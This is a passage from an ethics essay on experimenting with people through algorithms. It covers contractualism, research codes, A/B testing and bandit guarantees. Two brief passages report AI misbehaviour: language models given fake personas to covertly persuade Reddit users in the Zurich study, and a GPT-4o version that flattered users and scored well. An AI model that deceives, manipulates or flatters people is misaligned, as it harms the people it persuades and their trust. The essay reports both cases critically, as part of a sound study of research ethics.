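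Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends an ex ante view. In one case, adapted from Michael Otsuka, a government must either cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg or release a dust cloud over 40 million Californians, which will kill the one person among them with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who she is, but that particular person is certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer gives her objection full weight. In a second case, a roulette wheel will pick the victim at random. Until it stops, each Californian can object only to a one in 40 million risk of death, so the government may spare Bob's leg.

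On this view, real chance weakens an objection but ignorance does not. The view would protect both Zeta and the children on the lost list, but it also makes the strength of an objection depend on physics. Rüger doubts that chance exists except as a measure of what we don't know. And a computer usually draws lots by a calculation whose result follows from its starting number. If the navigation service had already fixed that number, the first driver might have a full objection, but if it used a truly random physical process, she would have almost none, and it is hard to see why she should care which it was.

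Suikkanen keeps the ex post perspective but also lets people object to having lived under a risk. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the danger. If it does fire, he can complain about both the danger and being shot. He may add these complaints together because both are his own, but he may not add other people's complaints to them.

Suppose a rule must settle whether to save one person from death or a hundred from paralysis. If the rule saves the one, each paralysed person can object to the paralysis and to having lived with a fairly high risk of it. If the rule saves the hundred, the person who dies can object to death and to having lived with a much smaller risk of it. If the difference in risk matters enough, the rule should save the hundred. Suikkanen does not say how much it matters, and argues that some version of his view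 will match the right answers, whatever they are. That helps to defend the theory but gives little guidance to a designer who doesn't yet know the right answer.

### Drawing lots among the commuters

Suppose the navigation service always sends Ann first. She expects to lose ten minutes, and each of the other commuters expects to gain two. Ann's objection to going is five times as strong as anyone else's objection to sparing her, so she can reasonably reject the arrangement, whether there are 999 other commuters or a million.

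If the service draws the first driver by lot, each commuter has one chance in a thousand of losing ten expected minutes and otherwise expects to gain two. Her overall expected gain is 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 10 = 1.988 minutes. Everyone expects to gain, so nobody can object before the draw.

Ex post, whoever is chosen to explore still has an 80 per cent chance of losing 15 minutes, an expected loss of 12 minutes. If nobody explores, each commuter has a 20 per cent chance of missing a ten-minute saving, an expected loss of two minutes. Because the explorer's expected loss is larger, the ex post view rejects even a fair lottery for a single road.

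But Scanlon's principles are meant to cover a range of situations. Suppose the service draws lots for a thousand such roads over the years. About 200 will be fast, saving each commuter about 2,000 minutes. Probably nobody will go first more than six times, and a commuter who went first on six slow roads would lose 90 minutes. Even the unluckiest commuter then ends up far ahead, so the two views agree that the service may explore.

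Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of a much worse lottery, a rule that picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments advance medicine enough, the rule improves everyone's prospects when it is adopted. A rule against ever interrupting a football match might do the same if accidents like Jones's are rare enough.

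Frick replies with what he calls a decomposition test. When a practice has several stages, people must be able to justify what they do at each stage to everyone it affects at that time. Forced experiments fail the test when a doctor approaches an unwilling subject, whose prospects are by then terrible. Vaccine 2 passes because no one knows at any stage which children it will not protect.

The test appears to rule out the commuters' lottery as well. Once the service has drawn Ann's name, she again expects to lose ten minutes and the others expect to gain two. The individual guarantee that Bahar and colleagues propose would also forbid sending her then. The service could tell Ann that she had the same chance as everyone else, but a doctor could tell the experimental subject the same thing. To allow one lottery and forbid the other, an ex ante contractualist needs another difference between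 them, such as how much the chosen person stands to lose or whether she agreed to take part.

The size of the loss matters in the drug example. If there are 2,000 patients and the doctor draws lots, each patient's expected loss from going first is 239.8 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.12 units, and her expected gain from someone else going first is about 0.2. Everyone's prospect improves by about 0.08 units. With 1,000 patients, it would worsen by 0.04. The lottery becomes acceptable at the same number of patients as in the utilitarian calculation, because when everyone has the same prospect, improving it is the same as improving the average. Drawing lots prevents the doctor from singling anyone out, but it gives no further protection to the patient chosen.

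A lottery can nevertheless be enough when the loss is grave. In *Theodical Individualism*, Mawson (2011) describes a commander whose platoon must cross dangerous country. The platoon as a whole faces the least risk if one soldier walks well ahead and draws any enemy fire. Nobody volunteers. Mawson thinks the commander should choose someone fairly, for instance by lot, and order him forward, even if the commander knows the soldier will be badly wounded.

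The judgements differ because the others stand to lose more in the soldiers' case. Without a soldier in front, an ambush might kill several of them. The later patients already have standard care that works tolerably well, and they would miss only a small improvement. The ex post view can explain both judgements, since it compares a wound with other soldiers' deaths in one case and a lasting injury with the loss of one unit of welfare in the other. The British ECMO trial is closer to the soldiers' case, because later babies also stood to lose their lives.

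### Paying the person who loses

Endörfer asks what we owe an unlucky person after the harm has happened. In the example, Jeb, an Amish farmer, lives under a flight path and never flies. Debris from an aeroplane hits him in his field, and he loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them are likely to be injured this way.

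Ex ante contractualists permit the flights because each person's risk is tiny compared with the benefits to travellers. Ex post contractualists seem required to forbid them, since losing an arm is much worse than travelling more slowly. Critics of the ex post view, including Elizabeth Ashford, point out that this reasoning would require us to give up many ordinary activities.

Compensation can change the ex post verdict. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's loss. If he is sure to receive it, the travellers who would have to stay on the ground have the strongest objection, and the flights may go ahead.

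It is hard to explain on the ex ante view why Jeb should receive the money. The airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone who is injured, or they could give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and pay nothing for injuries. Each scheme has an expected value of 50 cents to a person with a one in a million risk, so someone who judges only by expected value cannot object to the second, and should prefer it if the airlines raise the payment to a dollar. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar has already compensated him.

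Defenders of the ex ante view can say that everyone has a duty to help an injured person. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty is generous enough to be worth $500,000 to Jeb, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and their view no longer forbids the flights. If the duty covers only a trip to the hospital, giving Jeb no more than that is still callous. Defenders can also appeal to people's fear of ending up uncompensated, but a slightly larger payment to everyone would offset that fear.

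A reply based on caution about risk is stronger than Endörfer allows. Suppose the people at risk would each want at least $2 to give up the promise of $500,000 if injured. Paying all ten million of them would cost $20 million, while compensating the ten who are injured would cost $5 million. The travellers, who pay, would then have a reason to prefer compensation, and the people at risk would have no reason to oppose it. Endörfer responds that the extra cost to each traveller may be trivial. It may be, but even a trivial objection is enough if nobody has an objection on the other side. Still, this reply would make Jeb's compensation depend on its being cheaper for the travellers, whereas most people would say he should get it because he lost an arm.

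Compensation does not make everything permissible. It would be wrong to aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at someone's legs and pull the trigger, even if one then pays for the damage. Endörfer explains that a person can object to being treated this way apart from any loss it causes her. No one can compensate the dead, so if the debris would kill Jeb, the ex post view still forbids the flights unless stopping them would impose comparable losses on other people. Endörfer accepts this result and suggests that perhaps flight paths should not cross residential areas.

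The first driver is easy to compensate. The service could promise her something worth 15 minutes of her time if the new road turns out to be slow, and each of the other 999 commuters would give up the equivalent of about a second to provide it. She would then either break even or gain, so both kinds of contractualist could accept sending her. The first patient could not be compensated in this way if no payment would make up for a lasting injury.

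### Must the sufferer gain?

Some philosophers of religion defend a stricter requirement in debates about how a good God could permit suffering. As Maitzen (2009) states it in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, God permits a person to suffer undeservedly and against her will only if the suffering ultimately produces a net benefit for her. This requirement is usually called theodical individualism, after theodicy, the attempt to explain why God allows evil.

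To meet the requirement, the suffering itself must produce the benefit. Maitzen argues that compensating someone after harming them may make up for the harm but does not justify it. He bases the requirement on Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, and illustrates it with Jack, who dies in terrible pain. Only the pain could get Jill, whom he loves, to freely send him a card, and news of it brings his hospital generous donations. Maitzen finds this unfair to Jack, because the card is not remotely worth the pain to him and the donations go to others.

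If the requirement applied to designers, it would forbid sending the first patient, however many patients came later. The first driver's case is less clear. On a single trip, she gains only if the new road is fast. If she drives the same way every morning, she expects to come out ahead, but there is still an 80 per cent chance that she loses 15 minutes and gets nothing. Maitzen mentions a weaker version for a God who does not know the future. It requires only that a net benefit be highly likely, but the driver's 20 per cent chance would not meet that standard either.

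If God exists and always keeps to this requirement, then all undeserved, involuntary suffering benefits the sufferer, and we seem to have no duty to prevent it. Nobody has a duty to stop a child from receiving a painful vaccine that is certain to do her more good than harm. By the same reasoning, nobody would have a duty to stop a father from setting fire to his six-year-old son, as happened in a case Maitzen discusses. The philosopher Jeff Jordan concludes that believers should give up the requirement, while Maitzen keeps it and concludes that God does not exist.

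Eleonore Stump, who accepts a version of the requirement, replies that God can see which suffering will help a person but we cannot, so it is reasonable for us to relieve as much as we can. Maitzen answers that this shows at most that we are permitted to prevent suffering, whereas we sometimes have a duty to. He adds that the worse an innocent person's suffering, the more confident a believer should be that God allowed it for that person's benefit, and the less reason the believer has to step in. A believer could say that our duty comes entirely from God's commands, but Jordan objects that this replaces compassion with obedience. Mawson reports that Jerome Gellman has also challenged the claim that the requirement would remove our duty to prevent suffering. In *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, Maitzen maintains that the challenge fails.

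This objection has little force against a requirement on designers. The objection depends on a guarantee that suffering always benefits the sufferer, which no hospital or software company can give. A company with a duty to ensure that its users gain from any hardship it imposes may still break that duty or make a mistake, so other people still have reason to intervene.

Mawson's own objection matters more for designers. He uses the commander to argue that no such requirement binds human beings, since the soldier in front suffers for the others and gains nothing. According to Mawson, Maitzen has discussed quarantine in similar terms and holds that people resort to such measures only because they lack the knowledge or power to avoid them. God has no such excuse. (Mawson replies that even God cannot do what is logically impossible, such as creating people who are free to harm one another while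 ensuring that they never do.)

If Maitzen is right about human limits, a designer may impose hardship on someone who does not benefit from it only when the hardship is unavoidable. The commander has this excuse because there is no safe way to find the enemy. A navigation company has a much weaker excuse if it could send an empty test car but prefers not to pay for one.

The words "undeserved" and "involuntary" also leave room for exceptions. When a critic objected that taxes can burden an unwilling rich person, Maitzen answered that people who support such taxes think the rich deserve to face them because the taxes are fair. A navigation company could likewise claim that each commuter deserves her turn on the untested road. If every fair burden counts as deserved, the requirement no longer protects anyone a fair lottery picks.

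Maitzen and Mawson agree that if a soldier understands the danger and volunteers to walk ahead, the commander may accept, even if he knows that the soldier will be wounded and gain nothing from it.

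## Consent and the limits on experiments with people

Medical researchers depend on volunteers, but the codes that govern their work don't treat a volunteer's consent as enough. Researchers must also justify what they hope to learn, how much risk they impose and whom they choose.

### What the codes require

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. Its preamble reports the usual defence of human experiments, that they produce results for the good of society which no other method could. The code makes producing such results one of its ten conditions, but puts voluntary consent first. The person must agree without force, fraud or deceit, and must first know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment.

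An American national commission later looked for the principles behind such rules. *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now publishes, names respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Bird and colleagues sorted the demands on automated experiments under the same three headings. The World Medical Association's code for doctors, the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), dates from 1964 and covers research on identifiable human data as well as on people's bodies.

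Together the codes set five main conditions. The research must have social value, meaning its results must be worth having. Researchers must select participants fairly, obtain their informed consent, keep the risk as low as the study allows, and let participants withdraw.

Minimising risk includes asking whether the study needs people at all. A navigation company that experiments on drivers when it could send an empty test car would fail this condition. The Belmont Report requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for consent. It suggests that a research volunteer may want to know more than a patient does, because she is taking a risk that her own care doesn't require. Researchers may not threaten her or offer a reward so large that it distorts her judgement.

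The right to withdraw has grown stronger. The Nuremberg Code let a subject stop when continuing seemed physically or mentally impossible to him, whereas the Declaration of Helsinki lets participants leave at any time without reprisal. This right is little use in some experiments, since a driver stuck halfway down an untested road, for example, can't withdraw from the delay.

Fair selection of subjects became a condition because researchers had often used people who were easy to find or control. The Belmont Report notes that in the 19th century poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the benefit. To observe untreated syphilis, American researchers in the Tuskegee study left poor black men with the disease untreated long after an effective treatment had become available. The report recommends selecting less burdened groups first, and adults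 before children.

These conditions weigh benefits against risks, but within limits that protect each participant. The Belmont Report allows benefits to society to justify a risk, sometimes even when the participant gains nothing, but only if the researchers have protected her rights. The Declaration appears stricter, since the search for knowledge may never take precedence over participants' "rights and interests". Taken literally, that would forbid taking an extra blood sample from a healthy volunteer, because doing so is slightly against her interests. But the Declaration also permits research whose importance outweighs its risks and burdens, so it makes more sense to read it as protecting people from sacrifices they have not accepted.

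Newborns can't consent, so their parents have to decide. In the Harvard ECMO trial, the doctors asked for consent only from parents whose babies they had assigned to ECMO. The other babies received the conventional care they would have had anyway, and their parents did not know about the trial. If conventional care is the default, these babies lost nothing by being in the trial. But their parents might have wanted to know that another treatment existed and that their babies had been randomly assigned not to receive it.

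### Equipoise, and whether an algorithm can have it

A doctor who assigns her patients to treatments at random seems to break her promise to give each one the best care she can. The usual answer is that she may do so under equipoise, which means honest uncertainty about which treatment is better. One version requires the doctor herself to have no preference. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser standard, clinical equipoise, which requires the expert community to be uncertain or divided but allows the individual doctor to have a hunch.

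An algorithm that explores rarely meets the personal standard, because exploring means choosing an option that looks worse. The navigation service would be in equipoise only if the untested road had a 0.6 chance of being fast, because both roads would then take 30 minutes on average. In the original example the chance is 0.2, and a service that explores still sends the driver down the untested road. Thompson's rule begins in equipoise, with each treatment equally likely to be better. Equipoise ends as soon as the results favour one treatment, but the rule continues to give some patients the other.

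Clinical equipoise allows more experiments, because it requires only that experts disagree about which treatment is better. British doctors still disagreed about ECMO years after the Harvard team had stopped randomising. A navigation service or a news site usually has no comparable community of experts. It has its own estimates and perhaps a few engineers, who have an interest in running the test. An outside panel could look at the same data and judge whether informed people would still disagree about which option is better for users. A service with millions of users might gather enough data to settle that disagreement within a few hours.

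Equipoise is too strict a standard for small burdens. Few people would object if a music service played a listener the song they would probably like less of two. Research ethics also permits healthy people to give blood for a study that offers them no benefit and leaves them slightly worse off. This is allowed because they consent, but it leaves open how much a person may agree to lose.

### How much may a volunteer risk?

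In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. They don't have to wait for people to catch the disease, so the results may come sooner. In 2020 many people offered to take part in such trials for Covid-19. Critics thought the risks too high or too uncertain. By the time Britain held its trials, effective vaccines already existed.

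Steuwer (2024), in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*, proposes three ways to justify a risk to participants. The risk may be in the participant's own interest, as with ordinary treatment. This resembles the individual guarantee that Bahar and colleagues want for users. It may also be a risk that others could impose without her consent, like the small danger an ambulance poses to pedestrians. She would then need to consent only to the injections and the use of her records. Finally, she may waive her right against a larger risk for other people's sake, as long as her sacrifice is neither pointless nor excessive.

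The dispute is over what counts as excessive risk. The Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment if there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors are also subjects. In *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, Quigley (2024) argues against any fixed limit, because refusing a volunteer is paternalistic if she understands what she is doing and the expected benefit to everyone outweighs the expected harm. On this view, since we let people climb cliffs without ropes for the thrill and honour soldiers who risk their lives for others, it would be strange to forbid someone from taking an equal risk to end a pandemic.

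Alex London also compares research with risks that society accepts elsewhere, but uses volunteer firefighters and paramedics as the comparison, which leads to a much lower limit on risk. Quigley replies that the comparison with soldiers is at least as good. Soldiers are paid, and pay might tempt people to take risks they would otherwise refuse, so an unpaid volunteer's choice should worry us less.

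People can give informed consent to unknown risks if they understand that the risks are unknown. The first astronauts didn't know what space would do to their bodies, but they were aware of this and could still agree to go. Some critics of the Covid-19 trials held that nobody could give informed consent because nobody knew the risks, but that argument would also rule out the astronauts' consent.

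Steuwer gives a better reason for a limit. Letting someone climb a cliff requires only that we leave her alone, whereas researchers ask for volunteers and create the danger themselves. Suppose a skyscraper is on fire, and someone who runs into the basement has a tiny chance of putting the fire out but will almost certainly die. Even if it would be wrong to stop her, it doesn't follow that we may recruit and equip her.

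Armies also recruit people and send them into danger, so this difference alone does not undermine the comparison with soldiers. But an army would also struggle to justify a mission that was almost certain to kill a soldier and almost certain to fail. Suppose an experiment would kill one volunteer and had a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives. It would save ten lives on average, but Steuwer would still forbid it. If he is right, the limit depends on the chance of success as well as the expected number of lives saved. Supporters of a Covid-19 trial compared the risks to its young, healthy participants with those of donating a kidney, which are well within such a limit.

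Researchers can also change the dose. Suppose the usual dose infects 80 per cent of people who get a placebo, and one infection in a thousand causes serious harm. If 50 people get the placebo, about 40 will be infected, and each of the 50 has an 8 in 10,000 risk of serious harm. With a dose half as infectious, researchers need 100 people to get 40 infections, but each person's risk falls to 4 in 10,000. The expected number of serious harms stays the same, unless the smaller dose also makes the illness milder.

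Drawing lots to decide who gets the dangerous dose would also lower everyone's risk before the draw, but Steuwer rejects it because it fails Frick's decomposition test. A smaller dose passes because infecting someone with it is itself less dangerous.

Steuwer then argues that adding participants does not make a justified risk unjustified. If researchers may test a vaccine on 3,000 elderly people, they may test it on 300,000, provided that each person runs the same risk and the additional people bring enough additional benefit. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 has a 3 per cent chance of appearing among 3,000 people, but a 95 per cent chance among 300,000. The larger test would harm about three people on average and could prevent many more injuries once everyone receives the vaccine. This addresses the worry that a navigation service would violate people's rights merely by growing.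 On Steuwer's view, the service may add drivers if it can justify the risk to each one and learns enough from each addition.

### People who never volunteered

A volunteer in a challenge trial may infect her flatmate, who has not consented to the risk. Some proposals would therefore let researchers impose only a very low risk on bystanders, however valuable the study. Frowe (2020), in *Bystanders, Risks, and Consent*, argues that the permissible risk should rise with the expected benefit. Participants must consent because researchers use them, whereas any harm to bystanders is a side effect.

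Her conclusion follows from the doctrine of double effect. We let an ambulance speed through a town for a heart attack but not for a sprained ankle, although the pedestrians it endangers haven't consented in either case. It would be odd to set the same limit on risk for a trial that could end a pandemic as for one that might improve a hair treatment.

The argument doesn't justify a company's secret experiments on its users, who are not bystanders because the company needs their responses. It may justify imposing hardship on the people around them, such as residents of a quiet street that receives diverted traffic, but only if the hardship is proportionate to what the experiment achieves and the company has no safer way to learn.

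### The A/B illusion

A company often has to choose between two designs without knowing which is better for its users. It can give everyone the same design, or assign each person one of the two at random and compare the results. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks many people judge the random test too harshly. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, she defends a 2015 article she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, and gives the example of an employer who wonders how to help her staff save for retirement. The employer could send everyone the usual letter, or a letter that also mentions how much their colleagues save. Nobody would object to either choice. Meyer argues that if both are acceptable, so is tossing a coin to decide who gets which letter in order to find out which one helps.

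The test can also do less harm than sending the new letter to everyone. Suppose the employer has 1,000 employees, and the letter discourages people, so each one who receives it loses two units of welfare. If she sends it to everyone, they lose 2,000 units in total and she learns little, because savings might have changed anyway. If she sends it to half, they lose 1,000 units, and she can stop after comparing the two groups.

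Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for this attitude in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a vein. He could print the steps on the doctors' badges or on posters. Participants tended to rate a randomized comparison of badges and posters as less appropriate than either policy on its own. Reactions were similar in several other areas, including poverty reduction and the design of self-driving cars.

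Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. People in their studies rated a company's experiment no worse than the worst policy it contained, and often better. They also offered an arithmetical explanation for the hospital result. Suppose Ann rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, and Ben does the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If both judge the experiment by the policy they like less, they rate it 2, which is below the average for either policy, although neither of them dislikes experiments as such.

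To test this explanation, we can ask the same people about all three options, as Heck and colleagues did in five studies with 1,955 participants in *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (2020). People often rejected the experiment even when they approved of both policies, so the arithmetic may explain part of the earlier result, but apparently not all of it. The two teams' findings are compatible if the aversion varies with the setting. We can't tell from any of these surveys whether the people who object are making a mistake.

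Two policies can each be acceptable when applied to everyone but unacceptable when people are randomly split between them, because what each person gets affects how the others fare. A country may have everyone drive on the left or everyone drive on the right, but it may not assign each driver a side at random. An examiner may allow calculators or ban them, but may not give them to a random half of the candidates.

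The argument also fails if the company expects B to be worse and owes its users the better option, because the premise that it may give everyone B is then false. A doctor who thinks that drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and drug B 50 per cent can't defend a random test by saying that she could have given everyone B. Sending all thousand commuters down the untested road would also be wrong, since each would expect to lose ten minutes. The A/B argument therefore doesn't support the kind of exploration that makes the first driver's case difficult. It does support testing when a designer can't tell which option is better, which is also when equipoise holds.

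Meyer limits her argument to low-risk tests that examine a practice's effects on the people who live with it, and only where asking for consent would ruin the results, not where it would just be inconvenient. She excludes tests designed to find out how much more money a company can extract from its users. She also notes that the existing practice may be unacceptable to begin with. If a social network tried to swing an election, it should stop, and carefully comparing two ways of doing it would be no improvement. She favours independent review before a test and telling people about it afterwards. OpenAI's comparison of versions of GPT-4o shows that the choice of measure also matters, because a version that flatters people can score better in a well-run test.

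### Facebook's news feed

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. To test whether emotions spread through a social network, researchers counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words.

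When the results appeared in 2014, critics objected that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without telling them, and had made no attempt to exclude or look after vulnerable people. The average effect was tiny, but a few of the hundreds of thousands of people involved could still have been seriously affected. It also isn't clear that word counts measure mood. Someone may write fewer cheerful words because she feels sad, or because cheerfulness seems out of place among her friends' gloomy posts.

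Meyer defends the study on the grounds that Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw, with unknown effects. Some earlier studies suggested that friends' happy posts made people envious, and others that friends' unhappy posts were depressing. A company that ignored such evidence would have treated its users worse than one that ran a test. This is a good reason to do the study, but it doesn't explain why Facebook didn't seek independent review or tell people afterwards. Meyer thinks it should have done both.

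### Unpaid water bills in Nairobi

*Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with the city's water company. The company warned randomly chosen property owners with unpaid bills that it would disconnect them, and it cut off the water of some who still didn't pay. Payments rose. Nine months later, the researchers found no effect on access to water, tenants' mental wellbeing or how fair people thought the company was.

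Many academics were appalled that researchers had helped to cut off water to poor households. The people who lost their water were often tenants whose landlords owed the money. A measurement taken nine months later also can't show what a family went through while the water was off.

The researchers defended the experiment by citing the company's existing right to disconnect customers who did not pay. A utility that can't collect its bills may be unable to maintain its pipes or extend them to other poor areas, so the research question had social value. Under the A/B argument, if disconnecting everyone in arrears and disconnecting nobody are both acceptable, so is choosing between them at random.

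But the critics dispute that disconnecting everyone is acceptable, and the contract between company and landlord doesn't settle what the company owes the tenants. Meyer's argument also covers only low-risk experiments, and this one was riskier. If the company was going to disconnect people anyway, a random order might have been no worse for them than any other. The researchers would then have to show that the experiment caused no additional disconnections. It is hard to see how they could, since the study compared more enforcement with less.

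### An unauthorised experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted comments written by large language models. According to Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, the researchers told the models to invent a persona and share details of its past, and in at least one version to fit the argument to the user's likely background. One model posed as a black man and another as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers also had a model infer users' backgrounds from their earlier posts, and its instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

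According to a draft of the results, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human users' comments did. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

The researchers defended the experiment by saying that its subject was of great social importance, that asking for consent would have made it impossible, and that they had read the comments to check for harmful content. A university ethics board had approved disclosing the study to the forum's moderators after it ended. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission.

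The Belmont Report permits researchers to withhold some information from participants only if the secrecy is truly necessary, any undisclosed risk is minimal, and there is a suitable plan to inform people afterwards. The Zurich team had a fair case for necessity, because people who knew they were arguing with a machine would have reacted differently. Its case on risk was much weaker. Trott asks why we should assume that this instance of machine persuasion was harmless if such persuasion is dangerous enough to justify a secret study. The experiment also damaged users' trust that they were talking to people, which was something they valued about the forum.

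The A/B argument doesn't justify the Zurich experiment either. Facebook had authority over its own feed, and the water company had authority over its own connections. The Zurich team had no right to fill the forum with bots posing as people, so it could not justify using a few on the grounds that it was entitled to use many.

### Why companies and governments escape the rules

American federal rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply mainly to research that the government funds or conducts. Many universities extend similar review to all their research, but a company that spends its own money usually has no such duty. A company can also say that its test isn't research, because the Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge and the company only wants to know which button its own customers prefer. In a footnote, the report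 declines to set any policy on social experimentation and leaves the problem to a later body.

In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) looks for a difference that would justify this unequal treatment. Unregulated experiments are not always safer, since a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Both kinds of research take place on the same streets and websites, and both universities and companies do research for commercial reasons. The researcher's profession may be a more relevant difference, since scientists depend on public trust and public money, but companies also need public trust and test their cars on public roads.

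Unequal rules also give researchers a way to avoid review. In the Facebook study, two of the three authors had worked at Cornell University. Cornell's review board decided that they needed no approval because they were using data Facebook had collected on its own, although the published article credits all three with designing the research. Mollen does not accuse them of deliberately avoiding review, but others could use the same arrangement to do so.

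One could make the rules equal by loosening them for universities instead of tightening them for companies. Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, has argued that its line between research and practice overprotects research subjects and underprotects patients. A doctor can change her routine on a hunch without approval, but needs approval to study whether the change works. Reviewing every test would also be impractical for a company that runs thousands of them, most of which concern minor details such as the colour of a menu. It would be more sensible to base the amount of review on what people stand to lose. A company would then need outside approval to manipulate people's moods or wages, whether it called the activity research or product improvement.

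Many companies have ethics committees, but these usually answer to the company, which can overrule or abolish them. Meyer values the American requirement that a university's review board include at least one person from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist, because even well-meaning researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own studies.

### Are terms of service a form of consent?

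Facebook treated its users' agreement to its terms as consent, but this did not meet the standards of the Belmont Report, because the terms did not mention the experiment, its purpose or its risks. Forbes reported that Facebook did not add research to the uses of data listed in its policy until four months after the experiment. Adding it earlier would probably have made little difference to what users understood, since most people accept such documents without reading them.

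Agreement to the terms is also less voluntary than it looks. The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied stayed on TikTok and Instagram partly because leaving alone would have cut them off from their friends. If people can withdraw from an experiment only by leaving the whole service, many will stay because they would lose too much. Withdrawing from an experiment in a city can be even harder. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, argues that researchers who test technology in streets and homes often can't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the research. Someone who lives in an experimental house, for instance, may be able to withdraw only by moving out.

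A general agreement can still have some value. A person could knowingly sign up for a year of small, unannounced changes to her news feed if the company promised that none would carry more than minimal risk and that it would explain them afterwards. She would not know when an experiment was happening, so knowing that she had agreed would hardly affect the result. Those who agreed might differ from other users, a drawback Allcott and colleagues accepted when they paid volunteers to leave Facebook or Instagram.

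The navigation service doesn't need even that much secrecy. A road takes the same time to drive whether or not the driver knows she is testing it, so the Belmont Report's exception for incomplete disclosure doesn't apply. The service could show its users a switch labelled "send me on untested roads sometimes" and tell them how much time they should expect to lose. If one user in a hundred turned it on, a service with a million users would have 10,000 people testing roads, and any of them could turn it off before a job interview.

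## Writing a moral limit into an optimisation problem

A switch for volunteers works if the service can ask its users and enough of them agree. If a system acts on people who have not agreed to anything, its designer has to build the moral limit into the calculation.

### A penalty, a cap or a guarantee

Let G be the expected total benefit of an option, and let h(i) be the expected hardship it imposes on person i, where there are n people. The designer can subtract a penalty for hardship and choose the option with the highest value of

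G − λ × [h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n)].

The number λ sets how heavily hardship counts. She can instead cap the average hardship and choose the highest G among the options for which

[h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n)] / n ≤ H.

Or she can make a guarantee to each person and choose the highest G among the options for which

h(i) ≤ c for every person i.

For the thousand commuters, hardship can be measured as expected minutes lost compared with the 30-minute road. The first driver's hardship is 10 and everyone else's is zero, while exploring saves a net 1,988 minutes. With λ = 200, the penalty is 2,000 minutes, which exceeds the saving, so the service does not make her explore. If 2,000 commuters used the road, the net saving would be 3,988 minutes and the service would make her explore despite the same penalty.

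A cap on the average loss protects her even less. Her ten minutes come to 0.6 seconds per commuter, so a cap of one second allows the service to send her. It would also let the service take 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes, from one driver if nobody else lost anything. A guarantee with c = 0 forbids sending her, however many others would gain.

Each formula partly resembles an ethical theory. If G omits hardship, as a count of viewing minutes omits lost sleep, adding a penalty with λ = 1 gives the utilitarian sum, provided both terms use the same units. If G already includes hardship, λ = 9 makes each unit of loss count ten times, like the rule that a benefit must be ten times the harm. Enough small gains can still outweigh any injury. The penalty also ignores how well off the person was beforehand, which matters to prioritarians.

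Like a side constraint, a cap may not be exceeded for any benefit, however large. But it limits total hardship, not what the system may do to any one person, so a clinic could injure one patient to keep two others from injury. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) describes research on safe exploration that limits total reward or resource use over a system's whole run. Under such a limit, good results for some users can offset bad results for others.

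A guarantee is closest to contractualism, since it treats each person's claim separately instead of adding the claims up, but it leaves out the comparison between claims that contractualists make. If a television station guaranteed every viewer an uninterrupted match, it would have to leave Jones in the transmitter room. A guarantee about minutes also doesn't distinguish drivers the service deceives from drivers it informs, and it would stop a volunteer from testing the road unless the designer added an exception for consent.

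### Three standards for a recommendation

*Fiduciary Bandits* develops such guarantees for systems that explore. In its model, users arrive one at a time, and a single trial permanently reveals an option's reward. The default is the option with the highest expected reward at the start, which a user would choose on her own.

The strictest standard Bahar and colleagues consider requires the system to act as a delegate, doing for each user what she would do herself if she knew everything the system knows. A delegate is therefore a greedy algorithm and rarely learns much. Bahar and colleagues accept that a looser standard may be impossible in banking or health care.

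The ex ante guarantee lets the system draw its recommendation by lottery, provided that the lottery is worth at least as much as the default on average. If p(r) is the chance of recommending option r, m(r) is the reward the system expects from it and d is the reward the system expects from the default, then

p(1) × m(1) + p(2) × m(2) + … ≥ d.

The ex post guarantee requires m(r) ≥ d for every option with any chance of being drawn in the lottery. "Ex post" here means after the draw but before the user learns how her option turns out, whereas ex post contractualists look at how she ends up. A user can be unlucky under any of the three standards.

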